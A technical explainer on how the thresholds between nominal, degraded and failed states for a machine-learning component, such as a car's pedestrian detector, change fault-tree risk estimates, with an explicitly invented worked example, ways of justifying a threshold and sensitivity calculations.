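# How the Thresholds Between Nominal, Degraded and Failed Affect Risk Estimates for Machine-Learning Components

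## Turning an error rate into states of a fault tree

Fault tree analysis estimates how likely a system is to fail from the ways its parts can fail. In its standard form, it treats each part as either working or failed. Machine-learning components, such as the software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, are harder to classify this way because they give some wrong outputs even when performing at their best. Their error rate (the probability of a wrong output on one occasion, under the conditions at that time) also varies with light, weather and distance.

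To include a machine-learning component in a fault tree, an analyst can divide the range of error rates into a few bands, often with names such as nominal, degraded and failed, and treat each band as a state. A threshold is the error rate at which one band ends and the next begins. Somebody has to choose each threshold, and the choice affects the risk estimate.

### Events and gates

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one harmful outcome, the top event, and works down to its causes. The basic events at the bottom are failures that the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the levels. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) dates the method to 1961 and a missile launch control system.

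In the formal definition that *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) gives, every basic event has the value 1 (failed) or 0 (operational), and a function of all these values determines whether the whole system has failed. To get a probability of failure, the analyst replaces the ones and zeros with probabilities and combines them gate by gate. For two independent events A and B, meaning that the occurrence of one does not alter the chance of the other, the rules are:

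Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B)

Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A) × Pr(B)

The second rule subtracts the product of the two probabilities so that cases in which both events occur are not counted twice. When both probabilities are small, this product is tiny, and analysts often leave it out. This shortcut, called the rare-event approximation, overestimates the probability. If the events are not independent, the first rule becomes Pr(A) × Pr(B given A), which can be very different from Pr(A) × Pr(B).

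In Jahanian's worked example, an industrial safety function has to detect a hazard and then operate at least one of two valves to contain it. It can detect the hazard in either of two ways. The first needs two sensors and a logic solver (the unit that processes their signals), and the second needs a third sensor and a relay. The probability of being unavailable is 0.00088 for each sensor, 0.00056 for the logic solver, 0.00000048 for the relay and 0.0066 for each valve.

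An OR gate over the first path gives a failure probability of about 0.0023, and another over the second path gives about 0.00088. Detection fails only if both paths fail, so an AND gate multiplies the two probabilities, giving about 2 in a million. The two valves fail together about 43 times in a million. A final OR gate adds these to give a top-event probability of about 45 in a million. The valves account for nearly all of the risk, so better sensors would hardly change it.

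### Why two states suit a relay and not a detector

The relay in that example fits the two-state scheme well because at any moment it is either in service or under repair, with no third condition worth modelling. Jahanian treats it as a simple device with no hidden faults. It fails about 6 times in 100 million hours, and each repair takes 8 hours. Multiplying the failure rate by the repair time gives the 0.00000048 above.

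A pedestrian detector has no such natural break between working and failing. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on clear daytime driving scenes and then tested them in other conditions. One of them, YOLO11m, found 55% of the people in clear-weather images, 47% in snow, 45% in fog, 42% in rain and 36% at night.

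The gradual decline carries over to a detector in a working car, but these percentages are much too poor to stand for its error rate. They count single images, whereas a car's detector normally processes many images of the same pedestrian, and the detectors tested had no bad-weather training. The clear scenes also came from a different dataset than the others, so some of the gap may be due to the pictures rather than the weather.

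The error rate can vary widely even within a single kind of weather, such as rain. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, drove a sensor-equipped car on a test track in Virginia and photographed a parked car and a pedestrian dummy at distances from about 4 to 250 metres. They estimated the farthest distance at which a detector still met a chosen quality level with a chosen probability. That distance tended to shrink as visibility worsened, but detection quality also fell with distance within each condition and varied between images taken from nearly the same spot.

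Darkness and rain do not always raise a component's error rate. The detector in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) missed 0.17% of traffic signs at night and 0.67% by day, and fewer in moderate rain (0.34%) than in clear weather (0.52%). Its developers suggest that signs reflect headlights strongly, and that cars slow down in bad weather, which gives the system more frames of each sign. They also warn that the true night figure may be higher, because people checking the results have trouble seeing distant signs in the dark. Still, the contrast with pedestrians is a good reason to define a component's states by its error rate rather than by the conditions it operates in, since the same rainy night could put one component in its degraded band and leave another in its nominal band.

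An analyst could avoid defining states by putting one average error rate into an ordinary two-state tree. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure of this type. It uses fault trees to break a safety target for a whole autonomous system down into requirements on its learned components, and it measures a classifier by its probability of misclassifying a random input drawn from the distribution seen in real use. An average is enough for a component whose errors are independent of everything else in the tree. It is less useful when errors are concentrated in the dark and another part of the system is also weaker in the dark, or when the system is supposed to behave differently once the component gets worse. In those cases the tree has to record the component's condition.

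### Trees with more than two states

Reliability engineers faced this problem long before machine learning, with parts that wear out or lose capacity, and their theory applies here too. Huseby (2025), in *Domination and multistate systems*, calls it an obvious limitation to allow only two states, functioning and failed, and gives the standard replacement. Each component has a finite list of ranked states, from 0 (completely failed) to some best state. A structure function maps the states of all the components to the state of the system. With two states per component, this reduces to the ordinary functioning-or-failed model.

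The gates need new rules, because "occurs" and "does not occur" no longer cover the possibilities. *Constructive covers of a finite set* (2020) sets out the usual rules, which use the ranking of the states. A system takes the best state among its components if they are in parallel, where any one of them can do the job, and the worst if they are in series, where the system needs all of them. Parallel components correspond to an AND gate in a fault tree, since all of them must fail before the system does, and series components correspond to an OR gate. A degraded camera and a nominal radar make a nominal pair in parallel and a degraded pair in series.

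Barlow and Wu stated the general rule in *Coherent Systems with Multi-State Components* (1978): the system is in the state of the worst component in the best minimal path. A minimal path is a set of components just sufficient to keep the system working. In Jahanian's safety function, the third sensor, the relay and one valve form such a path. If that sensor were degraded and the relay and valve were sound, the path would be degraded, but the system could still be in its best state through the other sensors.

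Engineers can also write a rule for a specific system. In *Finite Degradation Structures*, Yang and Rauzy describe a railway control system that counts as failed if any of certain failures has happened, as degraded if none of those has happened but certain others have, and as working otherwise. They require the probabilities of a component's states to add up to 1. If two components are independent, the probability that one is degraded while the other has failed is the product of the two state probabilities.

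The extra detail increases the number of combinations. *Reference-state System Reliability method for scalable uncertainty quantification of coherent systems* (Byun, Ryu and Song, 2026) notes that N components with M states each have M to the power N joint states. Ten components have 1,024 joint states if each has two states and 59,049 if each has three, which is one practical reason to use few bands.

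For a component with an error rate, each state needs two numbers. The state probability is the share of demands on which the component is in that state, where a demand is one occasion on which it has to be right. The conditional value is the probability of a wrong output that the model assigns to the component while it is in that state. Multiplying the two for each state and adding the results gives the overall probability of a wrong output:

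Pr(wrong output) = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃

Here p is a state probability, c is a conditional value, and the subscripts number the three states. The states are mutually exclusive, so there is no overlap to subtract.

Adding states does not remove the difficulty of dividing a continuous quantity. *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* (2024) argues that models with discrete states require precise distinctions between them, while degradation can be gradual. A wrong threshold affects both how many demands fall into each band and which error rates the band's conditional value has to represent.

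### A worked example

The following example is invented, including all of its figures. A car has a pedestrian detector, and each encounter with a pedestrian is one demand. The detector's error rate, R, is the probability that it misses the pedestrian under the conditions of that encounter. Across encounters R follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2%. In this distribution low values are the most common and high values become steadily rarer, which is a plausible shape for a car that mostly drives in easy conditions. It also has a convenient formula. The share of demands on which R exceeds a value t is

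Pr(R > t) = e^(−t/0.02)

The formula gives error rates above 100% a probability of about 2 in 10²², which is too small to affect the results.

The analyst classes the detector as nominal when R is below 4%, degraded when R is at least 4% but below 8%, and failed when R is 8% or more. Putting these thresholds into the formula gives e⁻² = 0.135 for the share of demands with R above 4%, and e⁻⁴ = 0.018 for the share with R above 8%. The nominal state therefore has probability 1 − 0.135 = 0.865, the degraded state 0.135 − 0.018 = 0.117, and the failed state 0.018.

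The analyst uses conditional values of 0.01 in the nominal state, 0.05 in the degraded state and 1 in the failed state. The last column of the table uses unrounded state probabilities.

| State | Error rate R | State probability | Conditional value | Contribution to miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | below 4% | 0.865 | 0.01 | 0.0086 |
| Degraded | 4% to 8% | 0.117 | 0.05 | 0.0059 |
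| Failed | 8% or more | 0.018 | 1 | 0.0183 |
| All demands | | 1 | | 0.0328 |

The detector does not act alone. An emergency brake with its own sensing stands behind it, and the brake fails to act with probability 0.01, independently of the detector. The top event is a missed pedestrian together with a brake that fails to act. These two events meet at an AND gate, so

Pr(top event) = 0.0328 × 0.01 = 0.000328

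or about 3.3 in 10,000 demands. The acceptance target is 2.5 in 10,000. On this estimate the car exceeds its target by roughly 30%.

More than half of the miss probability comes from the failed state, although the detector is in that state on fewer than 2 demands in 100, because the fault tree assigns that state a conditional miss probability of 1. This value follows the fault-tree convention that a failed part contributes nothing, and an analyst with little test data from the worst conditions may prefer it. But it is pessimistic. Under the assumed distribution, the error rate within the failed band averages 10%, so the detector would still find nine in ten pedestrians there. Using the 2% average error rate over all demands, with no bands, would put the probability of the top event at 2 in 10,000, which is within the target.

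Assuming that the brake fails independently of the detector is optimistic. In the United States, IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among vehicles with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, but no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Carrier Management (2025) reported that newer systems do better in closed-course tests by the motoring organisation AAA, where vehicles avoided the dummy pedestrian at night 60% of the time in 2025, up from 0% in 2019. If darkness weakens both the detector and the brake, the brake is more likely than usual to fail when the detector has missed somebody. The correct multiplier is Pr(brake fails given a miss), which would then be above 0.01. The example still treats the two as independent so that only the thresholds can change the result.

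Nothing in the detector changes at an error rate of 4% or 8%, so another analyst with the same test data and fault tree might have set the thresholds at 3% and 7%, or at 5% and 10%. Those thresholds could have produced a different estimate, and the car might then have met its target.

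## Choosing thresholds and giving reasons for them

An analyst who sets the failed threshold at 8% should be able to explain why they didn't choose 7% or 10%. A good explanation depends on whether the threshold is implemented in the car or used only in the fault tree.

### Operational and analysis thresholds

An operational threshold is one at which the real system takes some action. Suppose a monitor in the example car switched the pedestrian detector off whenever its error rate reached 8%. The threshold would then be part of the design, and the analyst would only have to copy it into the model. The conditional value of 1 for the failed state would also be correct, because a detector that is off misses every pedestrian.

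Moving such a threshold only in the model would be a mistake. If the analyst raised it to 10% but the car still switched the detector off at 8%, the fault tree would assign a 5% chance of a miss to the 1.2% of demands with error rates between 8% and 10%, even though the detector would be off on those demands.

Engineers could move the threshold at which the car itself switches off the detector, which would change the actual risk. They would have to check that switching it off helps, because the detector would still find nine in ten pedestrians in the failed band. Switching it off reduces the risk only if the car does something safer instead, such as slowing down. The fault tree then has to include that fallback and its probability of failure.

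An analysis threshold, such as the 4% or 8% in the example, exists only in the risk model. The analyst can move it, but giving the failed state a conditional value of 1 is then a convention that needs its own justification, such as scarce test data. Without one, the obvious replacement is the failed band's average of 10%, which roughly halves the estimate from 3.3 to 1.6 in 10,000. The lower estimate is too optimistic, mainly because the nominal state's conditional value of 0.01 (1%) is below the nominal band's average of about 1.4%. Using the true average in every band gives 2 in 10,000, the same as the estimate without bands.

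A real monitor can rarely measure the error rate, because the car usually gets no signal that it has missed somebody. The monitor has to measure something else, such as how much the current images differ from the training images. SafeML, a set of monitoring methods for classifiers, takes this approach. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies SafeML to traffic-sign recognition in a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles following one with a human driver.

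For each image, the monitor calculates a p-value in each of three colour channels. The p-value is the probability of a difference from the training images at least as large as the one observed, if the image came from the same distribution. If the lowest of the three p-values is 0.01 or less, the system treats the sign reading as unreliable and falls back to a simpler form of cruise control, which makes 0.01 an operational threshold.

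In Arshadizadeh and colleagues' risk model, a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked events with a probability for each), the flag also raises the probability of the most critical state from about 4% to 54% for a vehicle within the speed limit. They give no reason for setting the threshold at 0.01, a common significance level in statistics. If the p-values behave as intended, each channel's p-value will be 0.01 or below on 1% of ordinary images, so checking three channels could flag up to 3% of them. An analyst modelling this vehicle would have to keep the 0.01 threshold, but could ask the vehicle's designers whether they meant to accept that many false alarms.

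### Why no threshold is uniquely correct

Analysts have much more freedom in choosing analysis thresholds. The example assigns a conditional value of 0.05 to an error rate of 7.9% and a value of 1 to an error rate of 8.1%, although the two rates hardly differ. No measurement of the detector could show that the boundary belongs at exactly 8%.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they divide patients by age or blood pressure. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, noted that there was no generally accepted method. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications* (2010) lists disadvantages of categories, including that there is no single right choice and that different choices sometimes lead to different conclusions. *Overcoming the pitfalls of categorizing continuous variables in ecology, evolution and behaviour* (2024) found that 30%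 of the papers it reviewed from six journals had categorised a continuous variable, and that these papers rarely explained their choice of breakpoint.

These sources are about statistical studies, but their argument also applies to fault trees because it requires only that the quantity be continuous. A justification can show that a threshold suits its purpose, but not that it is the only correct one. The reasons for a threshold usually come from the consequences of an error, the needs of users, the distribution of the data, or an earlier study or standard.

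### Consequences

One way to find a threshold is to start from the harm and work back to the error rate at which the rest of the system can no longer cope. In the example, the emergency brake fails on 1 demand in 100, so the probability of the top event on an encounter with error rate R is R × 0.01. Setting this equal to the acceptance target of 2.5 in 10,000 gives

R = 0.00025 / 0.01 = 2.5%

The detector and brake together meet the target on that encounter when R is below 2.5% but not when it is higher, although the car may still meet the target on average. This would be a good reason to end the nominal band at 2.5%, but it does not support the 4% in the example.

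The same division works with a human operator in place of the brake if someone has measured how often the operator fails to step in. Braking distance affects the detector's error rate because the analyst should count a detection as a miss if it comes too late for the car to stop. The same detector will therefore have a higher error rate at higher speeds.

A reader can check every step of this reasoning, but the result depends on the accuracy of the figures for the backup. If the brake failed twice as often in the dark, the limit for dark conditions would be 1.25%, and a single threshold for all conditions would be too lenient at night.

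If crossing the threshold triggers an action, the analyst can also weigh the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of failing to act. Medicine has a standard method for this, which Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) explain in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, using a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness: 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a cancer found and treated, 5% for surgery on a benign tumour, and 0% for a benign tumour correctly left alone.

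At the best threshold, t, the expected cost of treating a patient equals the expected cost of not treating her:

15t + 5(1 − t) = 95t

The solution is t = 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. The 80 is the benefit of treating a real cancer (95 minus 15). In general, the threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a correct alarm.

This formula can also show what an existing threshold implies. Suppose the example car slowed down whenever the detector's error rate reached the threshold. Slowing down would be useful when the detector was about to miss the pedestrian and needless otherwise. A threshold of 4% equals 1 / (1 + 24), so it implies that one useful slowdown is worth 24 needless ones. A threshold of 8% implies a ratio of only 11.5. The brake would prevent 99 in 100 of the collisions anyway, so the 4% threshold means accepting up to 2,400 needless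 slowdowns to avoid one collision if slowing down always works, and more if it sometimes fails. Engineers and regulators can debate that number much more easily than 4%.

The costs are often uncertain. Wynants and colleagues point out that reliable figures are rare and differ between health systems, and that even widely accepted thresholds change. In 2013, American cardiology guidelines lowered the risk threshold for preventive treatment of heart disease, and a later guideline from another US body raised it. Wynants and colleagues therefore recommend presenting results for a range of thresholds. Their formula also requires calibrated risks, meaning that about 6 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 6% have cancer.

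The cost method applies directly only to operational thresholds. Crossing an analysis threshold triggers no action, such as slowing a car or treating a patient, so there are no false alarms to account for.

### What users need

A threshold can also mark where a difference starts to matter to someone. Boedigheimer (1992), in *Customer-Driven Reliability Models for Multistate Coherent Systems*, argued that customers should define the states, because they will use the results to choose between products. For a continuous quantity, the analyst starts at the worst value and moves upwards, setting a threshold wherever the customer wants to record a change of state.

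Two customers can reasonably want different sets of states for the same system. In one of Boedigheimer's examples, a fighter aircraft can fly up to three kinds of mission. One commander wants four states, for zero, one, two or three kinds available, while another wants to know only whether all three are available.

Boedigheimer also gives an economic version of the method, which sets a threshold where the loss from poor performance equals the cost of fixing it. A car battery, for example, should supply 12 volts, and the customer's loss in dollars is 10 × (12 − V)², where V is the actual voltage. At 11 volts the loss is $10, the price of a recharge. At 10 volts it is $40, the price of a new battery. The battery's three states are therefore above 11 volts, from 10 to 11, and 10 or below.

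The thresholds depend heavily on the loss formula. With a multiplier of 5 instead of 10, they would fall to about 10.6 and 9.2 volts. The replacement threshold needs another reason, because Boedigheimer assumes that either remedy restores the full 12 volts. A customer could therefore always pay $10 for a recharge and never need the $40 battery. In practice, the reason might be that a very weak battery no longer holds a charge.

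Merging states can reverse a comparison. Boedigheimer describes two systems with states from 0 to 4. System A is in state 2 or better with probability 0.9, and System B with probability 0.8, so a customer who calls those states "good" and the rest "bad" would prefer A. But B is in its best state with probability 0.7, compared with 0.05 for A.

For a pedestrian detector, the user might be a fleet operator who can clean a lens, slow a car down or take it out of service. Thresholds that match these actions give the bands a practical meaning. However, pedestrians are also at risk, and an operator who pays for every delay but bears only part of the harm from a collision has a reason to set the thresholds too high. Users can say which differences are useful to record, but limits on harm to other people have to come from another source, such as a regulator's target.

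### Patterns in the data

Analysts can also derive thresholds from the measurements themselves, most simply with percentiles. *Heterogeneous Variational Inference for Markov Degradation Hazard Models* (Yasuno, 2026) uses percentiles to divide health measurements from 280 industrial pumps into eight states of roughly equal size. Each state contains between 11.8% and 13.1% of the 104,703 inspection records.

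Yasuno needed more examples of pumps moving to a worse state for the statistical model. Using eight states instead of four raised the number of these moves by 83%, from 1,371 to 2,512. The number rose because the pumps had more thresholds to cross, not because they deteriorated faster.

Equal shares may help a model of how quickly pumps deteriorate, but they contain no information about absolute risk. If every measurement had been twice as bad, the percentiles would have doubled too, and about 12.5% of the records would still have been in the worst state. Yasuno acknowledges that the model estimates movement between states, not the probability of failure, because the dataset lacks the necessary records of breakdowns and replacements.

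In the pedestrian detector's fault tree, setting thresholds that put a third of demands in each band could hide a difference between detectors. The thresholds would be error rates of about 0.8% and 2.2% for the detector with a mean error rate of 2%, and about 0.4% and 1.1% for a better one with a mean of 1%. Each state probability would be one third for both detectors, so with the conditional values still at 0.01, 0.05 and 1, both cars would get the same estimate of about 35 in 10,000, although one detector makes half as many errors. The difference would appear only if the analyst measured the conditional values separately for each detector.

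One advantage of percentiles is that an analyst can choose them before seeing any results. Altman considers three groups of equal size reasonable for this reason. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* (2012), a guideline for cancer research, says that splitting at the median or another percentile fixed in advance does not introduce bias, and warns against choosing a cutpoint after several analyses of the data. Fixing the percentile in advance protects against picking a threshold based on its result, but it does not make the threshold relevant to safety.

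Other methods choose the threshold that performs best on the data, for example the one with the fewest classification errors. Wynants and colleagues object that counting errors this way treats a false alarm and a missed case as equally serious, which is rarely appropriate. The best threshold can also change from one sample to the next.

Cluster analysis is a way to find natural groups in data, and these would be a good basis for states if the data had clear gaps. Yasuno used it to group the pumps by how fast they deteriorated. One calculation put 73% of them in the slower group and another put 40% there, although the second had not converged. Yasuno also rejected a three-group version because its smallest group contained 2.9% of the pumps, below a chosen minimum of 5%.

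That minimum makes sense for planning maintenance, but it could be dangerous in a risk model. It would remove the detector's failed state, which is rare but accounts for most of the estimated misses. The example also has no gaps for a clustering program to find, because the exponential distribution falls smoothly. The program would still produce groups, but their boundaries would depend on its settings.

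### Standards and earlier studies

Borrowing a threshold saves work and makes results easier to compare. Earthquake engineers routinely borrow thresholds when they estimate the probability that a given level of shaking will bring a building to a state such as slight damage or collapse. They often define these states by drift, the sideways movement of one floor relative to the floor below, as a percentage of the storey's height.

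*Damage-State Threshold Definitions in Analytical Fragility Assessment* (Abubakar, Awaib and colleagues, 2026) reviews 62 studies of reinforced concrete buildings that lack modern earthquake protection. Of these, 48 used thresholds from an established framework or an earlier study. Only 16 of the 48 fully explained why the values suited the buildings in question, while 28 gave a citation and a brief rationale, and 4 gave just a citation. The abstract puts the fully justified share at "fewer than a third", but 16 of 48 is exactly a third.

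The borrowed and newly derived values differ widely. For infilled frames, which are concrete frames with masonry walls between the columns, the threshold for slight damage ranges from 0.05% to 1% drift, a factor of 20. The study that used 1% is one of the four that gave no justification.

Some of the variation reflects real differences between buildings. One study of buildings in Pakistan used thresholds of 0.44% for bare frames and 0.08% for frames with masonry, which can crack at low drift. Other values seem to come from habit. One group used the same four thresholds for two types of structure that deform differently. Another study used 0.33%, 0.67%, 1% and 1.33%, and Abubakar and colleagues consider such even spacing more consistent with interpolation than with measurement. The 4% and 8% in the detector example may not come from measurement either.

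Poorly matched thresholds can affect decisions. The review describes a study of older apartment blocks in Israel in which generic damage curves from an American framework made the buildings seem more resistant to earthquakes than locally calibrated curves did.

This evidence comes from buildings, so it cannot show how often safety analysts borrow thresholds for machine-learning components. Abubakar and colleagues posted the review as a preprint in June 2026. One author screened the studies and extracted the data, and a second checked only a portion. The twentyfold range also covers different buildings and definitions of slight damage, so it does not measure the effect of careless borrowing alone.

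The review's conditions for a sound transfer are still useful. The original and new buildings should have similar construction details and fail in the same way, and both studies should measure the same quantity. For a detector, the equivalents would be similar training and operating conditions, the same type of error, and the same unit. The unit is easy to overlook, but a detector that misses 5% of images may miss a different percentage of pedestrians, just as a building with an average drift of 2% may have a larger drift in its worst storey.

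If the match is poor, an analyst can borrow only the method and measure new values. One team in the review did this for Italian buildings from before 1970. It kept an American framework's procedure for combining damage to individual components but replaced the component data with experimental results for the older construction.

### Linking a monitor to measured accuracy

An operational threshold often has different units from the error rate, so somebody has to establish how the two are related. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) did this by testing in *Keep your Distance*, an early attempt to set SafeML's thresholds systematically. They ran a trained classifier on labelled data and measured how far the inputs it got wrong were from the training data. They used the resulting distance as their starting threshold.

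They then raised the threshold in small steps and recorded how often it triggered an alarm in a driving simulator, where the classifier had to recognise different driving styles. Each test used a batch of 120 samples. An alarm was correct if the classifier had got every sample in the batch wrong, and false if it had got 80% right. For moderate drivers, most of the distance measures had a workable threshold. For dangerous drivers, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse.

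These tests left out the intermediate cases that matter most for a degraded state. A classifier with 0% accuracy has failed by any definition, and even 80% accuracy means an error rate of 20%, far above the 8% at which the example detector counts as failed. The tests therefore provide little evidence of whether SafeML could distinguish a nominal detector from a degraded one. Farhad and colleagues call acceptable performance a design decision that follows from the application's requirements. Designers have to set the acceptable error rate from those requirements, because testing can only convert that rate into a distance.

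In their 2025 platoon study, Arshadizadeh and colleagues cite this tuning method but use the fixed p-value of 0.01, and they concentrate on images that the classifier had misclassified. They do not report the classifier's error rates on flagged and unflagged images in normal use, which a fault tree would need. According to the SafeML documentation, no threshold is universally safe, and experts have to select and validate one for each application.

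An analyst can get the missing numbers by running the monitor on labelled data that represents normal use. The share of demands that the monitor flags is the probability of the flagged state, and the error rate among the unflagged demands is the conditional failure probability for the unflagged state. For flagged demands, the conditional failure probability depends on what the system does next. If the system ignores the component's output, it is the failure probability of the fallback.

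### A template for the written justification

A written justification should let a reader reconstruct the threshold without asking the analyst. Even a short record can prevent confusion like that in Yasuno's paper, which describes the older four-state scheme as using fixed thresholds in one place and quartiles in another. For borrowed thresholds, Abubakar and colleagues propose that every study state the construction quality, failure mechanism and measured quantity behind the original value. The template below adapts that idea to error rates and is filled in for the example's 8% threshold.

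| Item | Entry for the 8% threshold |
|---|---|
| Quantity and unit | Probability of missing a pedestrian, per encounter |
| Exact boundary | An error rate of exactly 8% counts as failed |
| Operational or analysis | Analysis; nothing in the car changes at 8% |
| Reason for the value | Convention only; twice the lower threshold |
| If borrowed: original component, conditions, type of error and unit | Not borrowed |
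| Conditional values on each side, with reasons | 0.05 below, as a round figure near the band's average; 1 above, by fault-tree convention, although the band's average is 10% |
| Data behind the state probabilities | None; an assumed exponential distribution with a mean of 2% |
| Other values that would be equally defensible | 7% to 10% |
| When the analyst fixed the value, and whether the risk estimate was already known | Not recorded |
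| Changes that require a new review | Retraining, a different backup, or new driving conditions |

The case in these entries is weak because convention is the only reason given for the value and nobody recorded when the analyst chose it. Convention may be acceptable for an analysis threshold if the estimate is nearly the same for any threshold between 7% and 10%. The analyst has to calculate the estimate across that range to check this.

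## Calculating how far a moved threshold shifts the result

The written justification for the 8% threshold listed 7% to 10% as equally defensible. Raising the failed threshold from 7% to 10% halves the estimate, from 4.4 to 2.2 top events per 10,000 demands. The acceptance target of 2.5 lies between those estimates, so the choice of threshold determines whether the target is met, and convention alone cannot justify 8%.

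An analyst can calculate how much each threshold affects the risk estimate and explain why. The effect depends mostly on whether the conditional values stay fixed when the threshold moves or change with the data.

### The effect of moving one threshold

Let a be the degraded threshold (4%), b the failed threshold (8%), and S(t) the share of demands on which R exceeds t. In the example, S(t) = e^(−t/0.02). The detector is nominal on a share 1 − S(a) of demands, degraded on S(a) − S(b) and failed on S(b). The miss probability, M, is the sum over the three states:

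M = c₁[1 − S(a)] + c₂[S(a) − S(b)] + c₃S(b)

Collecting the terms in S(a) and S(b) gives

M = c₁ + (c₂ − c₁)S(a) + (c₃ − c₂)S(b)

M = 0.01 + 0.04 S(a) + 0.95 S(b)

In this form, every demand starts with a miss probability of 0.01. The model adds 0.04 if R is above a, and a further 0.95 if R is above b. Only the last term depends on b, so the effect of moving the failed threshold is easy to tabulate.

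| Failed threshold b | Share of demands above b | Miss probability M | Top events per 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0498 | 0.0627 | 6.3 |
| 7% | 0.0302 | 0.0441 | 4.4 |
| 8% | 0.0183 | 0.0328 | 3.3 |
| 9% | 0.0111 | 0.0260 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 0.0067 | 0.0218 | 2.2 |

For a small move, suppose the analyst raises b by an amount d. Demands with error rates between b and b + d leave the failed state and join the degraded state. Their share is about f(b) × d, where f is the probability density of R, meaning the share of demands per unit of error rate. On each of those demands the model's miss probability drops from c₃ to c₂. Dividing the total change by d gives the rate of change:

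dM/db = −f(b)(c₃ − c₂)

The density of the exponential distribution is f(t) = S(t)/0.02, which is 0.916 at 8%. The rate is therefore −0.916 × 0.95 = −0.87. Raising b by a tenth of a percentage point (0.001) lowers the estimate by about 9 misses per 10,000 demands, although the detector misses as many pedestrians as before.

This calculation does not involve the nominal state. In *Discretisation Effects in Naive Bayesian Networks*, Bertens, van der Gaag and Renooij found the same pattern in a Bayesian network. When a continuous variable has several thresholds, moving one changes only the probabilities of the two bands next to it.

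Their work also shows what can go wrong if an analyst changes one probability but not the others that depend on the same threshold. Their example network estimates whether a breast lesion is benign from its shape and whether the patient is younger than a threshold age. Raising that age increases both x, the share of patients with benign lesions who are below it, and y, the corresponding share for malignant lesions. In their data, y was roughly x − 0.21.

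Suppose x rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If y stays at 0.29, the formula gives a 42% probability that a younger patient's lesion of a certain shape is benign, up from 31%. But y should rise too, to 0.59, and the probability then falls from 31% to 26%. Changing x alone therefore gets even the direction of the effect wrong. Similarly, in the fault tree, the analyst has to add any probability taken from the failed state to the degraded state.

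### Comparing thresholds by elasticity

The rate of change is awkward for comparing thresholds of different sizes. Elasticity, the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in a threshold, avoids this problem. Ignoring the minus sign, the elasticity for the failed threshold is

b × f(b) × (c₃ − c₂) / M = 0.08 × 0.916 × 0.95 / 0.0328 = 2.1

The density at 4% is 6.77, so the elasticity for the degraded threshold is

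a × f(a) × (c₂ − c₁) / M = 0.04 × 6.77 × 0.04 / 0.0328 = 0.33

Moving the failed threshold therefore shifts the result about 6.4 times as much as moving the degraded threshold, even though far more demands lie near the degraded threshold. A window 0.1 percentage points wide contains about 68 demands in 10,000 at the degraded threshold (4%), but only about 9 at the failed threshold (8%).

A demand that crosses the failed threshold changes the model's miss probability by 0.95, almost 24 times the 0.04 at the degraded threshold. A 1% change also moves the failed threshold twice as far, because it is set at 8% rather than 4%. Demands are 7.4 times as dense near the degraded threshold, but a 1% change in the failed threshold still shifts the result 6.4 times as much (23.75 × 2 / 7.4), so an analyst who looked only for the threshold with the most demands nearby would study the less important one.

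Elasticity describes the effect of small moves but is unreliable for large ones. Moving b from 8% to 10% is a 25% increase, so an elasticity of 2.1 implies a 53% fall in the miss probability, but the actual fall is 34%. Moving b to 6% raises the miss probability by 91%, while the same elasticity implies a 53% rise. The elasticity is 2.3 at 6% and 1.5 at 10%, so an analyst should recalculate the estimate across the whole defensible range.

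To find the effect on the top event, the analyst needs to know how strongly its probability depends on the probability of a miss, which reliability engineers call the Birnbaum importance. Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, define it as the derivative of the top-event probability with respect to the probability of a basic event. In the example it is 0.01, the probability that the brake fails. Multiplying this by the miss probability's rate of change gives the top-event probability's rate of change, 0.01 × −0.87 = −0.0087. The elasticity is still 2.1, because the top-event probability is 0.01 times the miss probability both before and after the move.

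An OR gate would reduce the effect. If an unrelated fault caused the same harm on 1 demand in 10,000, the total would be about 4.3 in 10,000. Only 3.3 in 10,000 would depend on the threshold, so the elasticity would fall to 1.6.

Some analysts give a learned component its own share of the permitted risk. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this in a fault tree for the alerts of an emergency braking system, where insufficient performance of the learned component is a basic event with a probability budget. The example detector's budget would be a miss probability of 2.5%, which is the acceptance target divided by the brake's failure probability. The same detector exceeds this budget when b is 8%, with a miss probability of 3.3%, and meets it when b is 10%, with a miss probability of 2.2%.

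Raising the failure threshold can lower the estimated probability of failure, just as improving the detector would. Au and Cao (2025), in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, derive a general formula for how sensitive the probability of exceeding a threshold is to a change in the system. This sensitivity equals the probability density at the threshold multiplied by the average rate at which cases at the threshold respond to the change.

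Suppose engineers reduced every error rate by 1%, lowering the mean from 2% to 1.98%. The error rate of a demand at 8% is four times the mean, so it would fall four times as far. The failed state's probability would fall by 0.916 × 4 × 0.0002 = 0.00073. Raising the threshold by 1%, from 8% to 8.08%, lowers that probability by the same amount, 0.916 × 0.0008 = 0.00073. Anyone using state probabilities to compare two versions of a detector therefore has to keep the thresholds the same.

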